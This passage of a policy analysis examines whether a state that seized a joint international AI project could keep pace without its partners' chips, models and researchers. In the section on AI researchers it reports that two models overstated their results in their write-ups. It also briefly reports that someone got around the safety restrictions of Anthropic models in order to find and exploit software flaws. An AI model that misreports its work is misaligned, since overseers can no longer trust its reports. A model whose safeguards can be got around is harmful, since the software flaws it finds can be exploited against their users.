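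The best test of how quickly seized hardware can be replaced will be Huawei's output in 2027, after the stockpile of foreign memory has run out. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. If Huawei made far more than that in 2027, and teardowns found Chinese memory inside the chips, replacement would be going much faster than expected. Teardowns are needed because sales figures don't show whether chips are domestic or assembled from foreign parts. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is already shipping its own HBM without naming the source, although no Chinese company makes HBM in volume.

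Meituan could settle whether Chinese chips can handle large training runs by publishing the logs of its own run, including how often it failed, how long it took and which chips it used. Other companies would then need to do the same at a larger scale, because one success on 50,000 chips would not show that sites using Chinese chips can keep up with sites several times that size.

China's record can't show how an American host would fare, because the United States already has the designs and most of the world's installed chips. That depends on how many leading AI chips the United States could make without any step in Taiwan, South Korea or Europe. If factories in the United States could make the processors and memory and package them in large numbers, the partners could withhold only lithography machines and optics, which would take years to have an effect.

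## How fast a seized system falls behind without further training runs

Even if every chip keeps running, the seized model becomes outdated. How far the host falls behind depends on whether it continues training.

If the host stops training the seized model, the model keeps its abilities while rivals overtake it. It has no information about laws, events or software that appeared after its training data ended, although its operators can paste newer documents into their questions. Nobody corrects the flaws that users and attackers find in it unless the host's engineers can build filters around it.

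If the host keeps training, it loses only what the partners would have added, such as new chips, their researchers' ideas and models trained elsewhere. Its remaining staff will find some improvements and can read what other laboratories publish. The decay rate d therefore depends on how fast the frontier advances and how much of that progress the host can reproduce alone.

### Measuring the pace of better methods

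AI tests go out of date within a year or two because the best models start getting everything right, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. On that scale the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

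The same scale also predicts fairly well how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need for it. At 0.55 units a year, that length doubles about every five months. After one year, the rivals of a frozen system would handle tasks about five times as long, such as a working week's tasks if the frozen system could do a day's.

Some of this progress comes from larger training runs and some from better methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained four sizes in each generation with the same recipe, so the differences within a generation show the effect of compute alone. They assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a number b for the quality of the methods. The average k for the Llama models was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing 0.297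 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 5.9, so the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold falls in the compute needed, and the third implies a twentyfold fall. The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses a slower estimate, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year.

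Developers have better data on their own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model compresses text before later training makes it useful to people.

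Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If capabilities rose quickly while training runs stayed well below what outsiders had guessed, better methods must explain much of the rise. Outsiders can't check McCandlish's claim because laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret, and since it covers only most models, the strongest ones could have used more.

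Kaplan's two statements are consistent because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this by assuming that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. A host whose stock of chips has stopped growing would then improve its methods more slowly too. Epoch AI adds that some methods show their full benefit only in large training runs, so a host could read about such a method and gain little from it.

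The frontier may be moving faster than these averages suggest. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the four years before. Loss on one company's code isn't the same as general ability, so this doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic's overall progress may already be twice as fast as it was before AI systems contributed much to the research.

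### What missing methods cost a host

If a host gets no new methods for six months while training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a simple estimate is that it needs about 2.4 times (6^0.5) as much compute as its rivals to train an equally capable model.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Extra compute after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
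| 6-fold | 2.4 times | 6 times | 36 times |
| 20-fold | 4.5 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Because of the host's shortage of chips, a seized cluster that began as the world's largest would have about 38% of the leader's computing power after a year. Its training methods would also be a year out of date, which would reduce its effective computing power by another factor of six, to about 6% of the leader's.

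That is close to the worst case, because methods spread as researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to one another. If the host learned every new method three months late, it would need about 1.6 times the compute of its rivals (6 to the power 0.25), however long the dispute lasted. Cutting off knowledge therefore does lasting damage only if the partners can keep their methods secret for a long time.

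Copying an existing result also seems to take much less compute than reaching it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed to match a level others had already reached fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Part of that fall probably reflects a few early models whose developers used far more compute than they needed, which makes the later ones look unusually efficient.

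Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 in January 2026 in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, about a ninth to a twelfth of the estimate for GPT-5. The average trend, a sixfold improvement per year, would have predicted a saving of a little over half. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it were twice the true figure, Moonshot would have saved far more than that.

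Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed fixed, against 0.55 for the frontier. At those rates, a host that kept up with every new method but had a fixed stock of chips would fall behind the frontier by about five and a half months each year. The uncertainty is again wide, and the lag could be anywhere from one month to ten.

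Losing staff would make the host fall behind faster. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If the project lost half of its research labour but kept its chips, methods would improve at 68% of the old pace (0.5 to the power 0.55). The host would then fall behind by about seven and a half months a year, compared with twelve months for a frozen model. The formula is an assumption about how the two inputs combine, and whether half is the right share depends on who leaves.

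### How far behind the followers are

The closest real-world measure of catching up is the gap between *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and *closed* models, which their developers keep on their own servers. Chinese companies now make many of the best open-weight models, with far fewer chips than the American laboratories.

Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests to measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best model of any kind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test is generous because it counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap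 grew to six months.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, so the stricter figure looks more accurate. In its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found a gap of three months and 7 points.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured lag as the time since the first closed model with an equal or higher score became public. Several leading open-weight models trailed by two to six months when they came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because the model had not changed. A system cut off from further training would likewise fall one more day behind for each day of the cut-off. Amazon's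 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These indexes probably understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see or practise on. Closed laboratories also withhold some of their strongest systems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, lists three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of the best model on sale.

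A seizing host would start with an advantage over these followers, because it would have a working frontier model and staff who had helped to train it. But Chinese developers have had advantages of their own. They have had years to build their teams, and they could buy, rent or smuggle at least some foreign chips and learn from American models. It is therefore a reasonable guess that a capable host that kept training would settle four to ten months behind the frontier. A Gulf state that lost most of its foreign researchers would probably fall further behind.

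A host with enough chips can also download the best open-weight model and run it in place of the system it seized. Open models trail the frontier by four to ten months, so the host can switch once the frozen system falls further behind than that. The host's lag then stops growing as long as other companies keep releasing good open models.

Those releases might stop. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future models from its companies, and note that the United States considered limiting access to Chinese models in July 2026. They advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, since nobody can withdraw a file already on a country's own machines. But a saved copy, like any model that gets no further training, falls behind newer ones.

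### Distillation and the access cut of June 2026

Part of the followers' speed probably comes from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers (ideally with the reasoning that led to them), and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments and expert labelling behind those answers, so the follower avoids much of that cost. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculations because the compute used in a distilled model's own training run doesn't include the compute that went into the stronger model.

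The host could distill the seized model into smaller, cheaper ones, but these could do little that the seized model couldn't. To close a growing gap through distillation, the host would need access to newer models, and their developers could refuse it.

Access to AI models can end quickly, as a US order showed in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The reported reason was that someone had found a way around the models' safety restrictions and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that used them through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

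On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, with tighter restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Legal commentators described it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model.

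The episode suggests that the location of the weights matters more than the speed of later progress, although it is not a test of a seizure because the foreign users had never held the weights. A host that has the weights falls a few months behind in the first few months, while a host that reaches the best model through a foreign server loses access to it on the first day. Minority partners could therefore get much more leverage by training or storing the strongest models elsewhere and letting the host use them remotely.

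But the June cut also hurt the state that made it, because it disrupted American users and gave other governments a reason to look for substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A host that had seen the cut would probably want the weights on its own soil before it signed anything.

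### Where a lag of some months matters

A tax office that uses AI to sort letters would hardly notice that a better model existed. *The State of Open Source AI*, a September 2026 survey by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they could complete. It concluded that either would do for tasks under eight hours. Much of the work of defending computer networks doesn't need the latest model either. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting through security logs, deciding which flaws to fix first and reviewing code.

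A model that is only a few months behind overall can be much weaker in the most advanced cyber attack and defence. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it was 95 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure. British and American government testers then compared it with leading closed models whose safeguards had been switched off. In one set of 41 tasks, the models had to exploit flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did in about 20 of the tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

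A lag of about three months in general ability went with a complete gap on the hardest part of one military-relevant skill. This result comes from a single set of 41 tasks, and a later open model might close the gap quickly. But a government that seized an AI project for an advantage in cyber conflict would have good reason to worry about even a short lag.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. For a host, the risk comes more from outdated software than from an outdated model. A seized data centre that stopped receiving updates would stay exposed to every flaw that its former suppliers fixed and announced, and attackers could exploit those flaws with free models instead of frontier ones.

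### A range for the decay rate

The evidence measures lag in months, but the model of the host's choice uses the share of value lost each year. One way to convert between them is to estimate how many months of lag would halve the system's value to the host. The estimates below (60, 12 and 6 months) are guesses, guided by the uses just described. A frozen system falls 12 months further behind in a year, while one that the host keeps training with half of the research labour falls about seven and a half months further behind.

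| What the host wants the system for | Lag that halves its value | d with a frozen model | d if the host keeps training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work in government and business | 60 months | 13% | 8% |
| Selling AI services against frontier rivals | 12 months | 50% | 35% |
| Cyber or military competition with a frontier state | 6 months | 75% | 58% |

Failing chips would add up to about 5 percentage points to d, the rate at which a seized system falls behind. A patient host with half of the system's value needed a d of about 11% to prefer cooperation. On these figures, that host would be close to indifferent between seizure and cooperation if the system did ordinary work, and either competitive use would easily deter it from seizure.

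Those rates assume the lag keeps growing. If it levels off, because the host can switch to open-weight models or pick up published methods, a constant d overstates the damage. Suppose the host gets the system's full value in the first year and a fixed share f of it in every later year. With b at 0.9, seizure is then worth (1 + 9f)V, and cooperation is still worth 5V. Cooperating is better for the host only if f is below 44%.

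If the lag settles at six months, f would be 71% for the host that sells services and 50% for the host in military competition, and both would seize the project. If it settles at ten months, f would be 56% and 32%, and only the military competitor would be deterred. These four cases are equivalent to a steady yearly loss, d, of between 4% and 18%.

Market prices give a rough idea of what models that trail the leaders are worth. Mozilla found that the best open models scored within two or three points of the leading closed ones on a common index, at 30% to 60% of the price. These prices probably understate the value of a slightly older model to a government, because any company can offer an open-weight model and competition pushes its price down towards cost.

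A plausible d is therefore 35% to 75% a year for a competing host that keeps falling further behind, and roughly 5% to 20% for a host that has ordinary needs or whose lag can level off at a few months. The lower range spans the 11% threshold, so for many hosts the loss of further training runs would not settle the matter by itself. How high d rises would depend more on whether partners give access to their newest models, and how many months they can keep their methods secret, than on the general pace of AI progress.

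If the pace of progress has really doubled since 2025, each month of lag puts the seized system twice as far behind in capability, and it would lose value for a commercial host about as fast as it does for the military competitor in the table. Even this faster loss wouldn't deter an impatient host (b = 0.5), because a twelve-month-old model is still useful.

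## Whether the host could do without the partners' researchers

With a fixed stock of chips, a host would fall behind by roughly five and a half months a year if it kept all its research staff, and by seven and a half if it lost half of them. How many it lost would depend on how many came from partner countries and how many of those chose to leave. AI might do part of the work of those who left.

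So far, chips and data alone have not been enough to reach the frontier of AI. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had plenty of both but seems to have struggled to get there, partly because it had too few leading researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to fix this by offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

### What the count of 87 researchers measures

Abecassis and colleagues think a group of bridge powers could "call home" a large share of the world's leading researchers, perhaps a majority. Their evidence is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. They took the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar on October 25, 2025, and checked their public biographies.

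That either-or rule mixes people in very different positions. A Canadian professor in Montreal meets both conditions, but a Canadian who moved to California in 1995 and has American children also counts, as does an American who works in London. The published figure doesn't show how many of the 87 live in the United States. Those who do are the most likely to work at an American site and the hardest for their countries of birth to withdraw.

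The count covers every country except two, whereas a joint project might have nine founders. An Indian researcher in Seattle would be among the 87 if cited often enough, but Forethought's proposed founders would have no claim on that person. And if Britain or France hosted the project, it could keep its own nationals on staff.

Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. A statistics paper from 2001 has had 25 years to collect them, while an engineer who fixed a failing training run last month may have none. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets and avoid revealing crucial technical information, so much of the most relevant work never appears in a citable paper. People also choose their own labels on Google Scholar, and many engineers don't have a profile.

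This last bias could understate foreign talent as well as exaggerate it. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, The New York Times reported that all eleven researchers named in the announcement were immigrants. But seven were born in China, which is not a founder in Forethought's plan or part of the bridge-power partnership, so a frontier laboratory can depend heavily on foreigners without depending on the partners.

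### Whether partner nationals would leave

The best evidence on emigrants concerns Chinese researchers in America. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, even though relations between the two countries had become much worse and China had tried hard to attract such people back.

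The study suggests that settled emigrants don't leave because their two governments have fallen out. But nobody had seized a project these emigrants worked on, and a seizure might make more of them leave. New arrivals may also be more sensitive to such disputes. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. An American host could probably keep most of the immigrants it already had but would struggle to recruit new ones.

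The host could use high pay to help keep foreign researchers. Paying 300 of them $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, much less than the nearly $21 billion that a leading cluster may cost in 2028. The partners could make counter-offers, but they would also have to provide chips, because researchers who left the project's largest cluster would give up the best place to do research.

Residence rights could matter as much. A researcher whose visa depends on the job may have only weeks to find another employer or go home, and the host could offer permanent residence to anyone who stayed. Threatening to cancel visas would be riskier, because cancelling a few might frighten away people the host wanted to keep.

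Some people would leave out of conviction. Forethought thinks that researchers from other countries might become nervous about helping to develop AGI if that would leave the United States wholly dominant, and that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project. It offers both as reasons for the United States to join an international project. A seizure would raise both concerns again, so the host might lose some of its own nationals, whom the partners had no power to recall.

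A host can also stop people from leaving. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These limits applied to Chinese nationals. Holding foreign researchers would turn a treaty dispute into a hostage crisis. It would also be a bad way to get research done, because a manager can't easily tell a researcher who has stopped trying from one whose experiments have failed. Exit limits would work better for keeping the partners from using the project's methods in their next attempt.

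#### Bans by the home state

The partners could forbid their citizens to work for the host. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes how such a ban might work in its proposal for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The proposal's "do-not-assist" rules would apply to people and companies wherever they were. Member states would make it unlawful for their nationals to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or otherwise enable the banned research in any country, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The agreement would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

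The United States has used a narrower rule of this kind. In October 2022 it required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and equipment companies withdrew American staff from Chinese plants within days. The staff complied because they wanted to keep their American status and their employers feared American penalties. A Canadian or Dutch ban would have less force over somebody in California who had become an American citizen.

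MIRI argues that the rules are needed because few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving to a country outside the agreement would give it disproportionate capability. In a joint project, this scarcity makes the partners' researchers hard to replace, but the host might still have enough of the right people even if nine-tenths of them obeyed a ban.

The host's loss would depend heavily on who the foreign researchers are. Suppose, for illustration, that an American site has 1,000 equally skilled researchers, of whom 400 are Americans, 400 are settled immigrants and 200 are on secondment from partner governments. If 13% of the settled immigrants leave, as in the Carnegie study, and 90% of the seconded staff do, 768 people remain. By Tadepalli's formula for the pace of software progress, new methods would arrive at 86% of the old pace, adding a little under a month to the host's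 lag each year. If all 600 foreigners left, new methods would arrive at 60% of the old pace.

If the site were instead in a Gulf state, with 100 nationals, 100 settled foreigners and 800 people on secondment, 267 would remain at the same rates, and the pace would fall to 48%. Partners who want leverage from their researchers would therefore do better to send staff on secondment, with jobs to return to, than to rely on the nationality of people who have already emigrated.

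### How much of the research AI already does

The host could try to replace the partners' researchers with AI, perhaps with the system it had seized. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where people and AI collaborate, but Claude did none of it entirely alone.

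To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 types of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the findings on a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

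A model from the same family did both the investigation and the grading, which is an obvious weakness. The sample also leaves out whatever people settled in conversation, which may include decisions about which ideas to pursue. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean producing a quarter of the progress. If the quarter Claude led was routine, losing it would slow a laboratory much less than losing the few people who chose the direction.

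*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week outside study of how AI assistance affects the speed of Anthropic's work. METR examined the company's performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic without AI assistance would work at about 1.2 times its old pace, or 60% of its present one. Losing AI assistance would then slow Anthropic about as much as losing all 600 foreigners would slow the American site.

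The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

AI has also started to make choices that researchers make. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague instruction. Such a system could give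 real help to a host that had lost its specialists in that stage.

#### Where AI researchers fail

AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human researchers' paper, achieved 15% and 2% of that method's gain, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

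Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and had those researchers judge the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. The project's members had recorded their own predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

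Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. But the two tests agree with Anthropic's internal figures about where AI helps. AI speeds up building, running and correcting, but people still need to decide what is worth trying and whether a result is real. A host that seized the project could probably do without many of the partners' engineers. Losing their best scientists would hurt it more, and the partners may have only a few dozen of them at the site.

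### Why automation makes chips matter more

If AI does more of the research, a host loses less when foreign researchers leave. But AI runs on chips, so the more a laboratory relies on AI for research, the more it depends on chips, which the partners may still control.

The table compares a laboratory where people do all the work with one that has 100 human researchers and AI that does as much work as another 900. The comparison assumes that human and AI work are interchangeable, that the amount of AI work is proportional to the number of chips, and that Tadepalli's formula holds (labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45).

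| Who does the research | Pace if half the people leave | Pace if half the chips are missing |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 68% | 73% |
| People one-tenth, AI nine-tenths | 97% | 53% |

In the laboratory without AI, losing half the people does slightly more damage than losing half the chips. In the automated one, losing half the people hardly matters, but losing half the chips almost halves the pace, because the chips run both the experiments and the AI researchers. The doubtful assumption is that AI and human researchers are interchangeable. If people must still choose the direction of research, as the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues suggest, the 97% is too high.

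The Decoder reports that in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, AI systems design their successors without human help, and only compute limits the pace of progress. A host would then no longer need anybody's researchers, and partners without a hold on the chip supply would have lost their last leverage.

Forecasters disagree about how much chips already limit the gains from speeding up research labour. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that research labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double overall progress. Tadepalli's formula gives about 3.5 times. Anthropic's estimate, as Redwood Research interprets it, implies closer to 40 times, which Redwood Research finds far too high. The larger the true number, the less a host gains by replacing people with AI while its chips stay the same.

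Like any other seized model, a seized AI researcher becomes outdated. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If all research work sped up that much, a host stuck with the older model would be as badly off as one that had lost 44% of its research labour (1 − 1/1.8). Its methods would improve at about 72% of its rivals' pace, even if no researchers had left.

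One short, well-defined task can't show that this figure holds for research in general. But it does suggest that partners may gain more leverage by withholding new models than by recalling their researchers, who can refuse to return.

### Measuring what the partners' people add

A partner could not learn from most current measures whether its researchers were still needed. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research because of its sample size and framing, and because people have difficulty judging their own speed.

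Output figures also have problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Kwa started from the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

METR's pilot offers a better design, because it compares people who work on the same task. A joint project could give several teams the same research question, the same AI and the same number of chips, with some teams made up only of host nationals and others of the usual mix of nationalities. The question should be one whose answer an outside laboratory has found but not published, as in the work of Kirgis and colleagues, so that neither the teams nor the models know it. The teams would need weeks rather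 than eight hours, because choosing what to try is the part of research that AI still does badly.

If the host-only teams did nearly as well as the mixed ones, the partners' researchers would no longer be much of a check on the host, and the partners would have to rely on chips or on models kept elsewhere. If they did much worse, secondments would be worth defending in the treaty. The project should repeat the test with every new generation of models, because a result from February 2026, when Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research, would have been a poor guide by August. Testing some teams with a year-old model would also show how much the host would lose if the partners withheld new ones.

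That test does not measure whether researchers would actually leave. The closest available evidence is probably in the personnel records of Chinese chip companies after October 2022, which would show how many American citizens and permanent residents resigned, how many got licences, and how many gave up their American status to stay. If most of those who had lived in China for a decade stayed, partners should assume that a ban would mainly remove the people they had sent themselves.

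## How host-country staff absorb tacit know-how

A host loses less when foreign researchers leave if its own staff have worked beside them for years. Cutting off chips, updates and new models can't remove what the host's engineers already know. A joint AI project would train local people every day, as the foreign mines did in Vernon's account.

### Skill that people can't write down

Some of what a project's staff know is in its code, reports and training records, which the host would get in a seizure. The rest is *tacit know-how*, skill that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because most people who can ride couldn't write instructions that would keep a beginner upright.

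The chemist Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* in the CIA's journal, Polanyi's interest was partly political. He feared governments that wanted to plan science, and he thought tacit knowledge was too personal for a state to possess. If he was right, a host could seize a joint project's building, chips and code, but it would keep only the tacit skills its own nationals had learned before the foreign staff left.

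In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how a new kind of gas laser spread from a Canadian defence laboratory to Britain. The Canadians first operated the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. In 1971 Collins, a sociologist, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

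The laser was small and cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had received staff from one. Four of the twelve links that Collins traced involved people moving for a long period.

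In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave an example of what the visitors learned. A scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally set the heavy capacitor down on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change of current) was too high and the laser wouldn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The original builders couldn't have put every detail like this in a paper, because they didn't yet know which ones mattered.

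For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed American bomb designers and compared the histories of several national programmes. *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie's book that includes a version of the study, reports that a new designer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of everything he knew but gave up.

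Britain's experience is the closest to that of a partner in a joint AI project. More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, before an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. They had left their papers behind, so they helped to write a manual from memory. Copying the bomb still took five years, longer than the original project. The scientists lacked knowledge of the areas where none of them had worked, such as how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. Soviet scientists, who had a detailed description of the same bomb from a spy, took four years to copy it.

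These durations overstate the delay caused by missing skill, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, and Britain had fewer resources for this. A host that seized an AI project would already have the chips and the site. Both countries' first tests succeeded, and Dennis concludes that lacking tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it.

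### What is tacit in training a frontier model

During a long training run, the model's loss may suddenly jump or stop falling. An engineer then has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy, change the settings or remove some of the data, while an enormous cluster does no useful work. Choosing data also takes judgement, because a team may find out only weeks later whether it chose the right texts, proportions and amount of filtering.

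Researchers also need to know which published ideas work. Papers mostly report successes, often on small models, while a laboratory that has tried fifty published ideas at full scale knows which ones failed. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

AI models already have some of this judgement. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs. They gave 11 language models each run's settings, code and the first fifth of its curve, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves. The best curve-fitting program, which used only the numbers, scored 0.62. On the noisier curves of reinforcement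 learning, where a model learns from rewards, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail.

A host short of experienced engineers would most need help with failing runs, so its partners' engineers would still be useful to it. Zhao and colleagues think that what the records contain limits how well failures can be predicted. If so, experienced engineers may not foresee failures from the curves either, and their value would be in knowing what to do after a failure.

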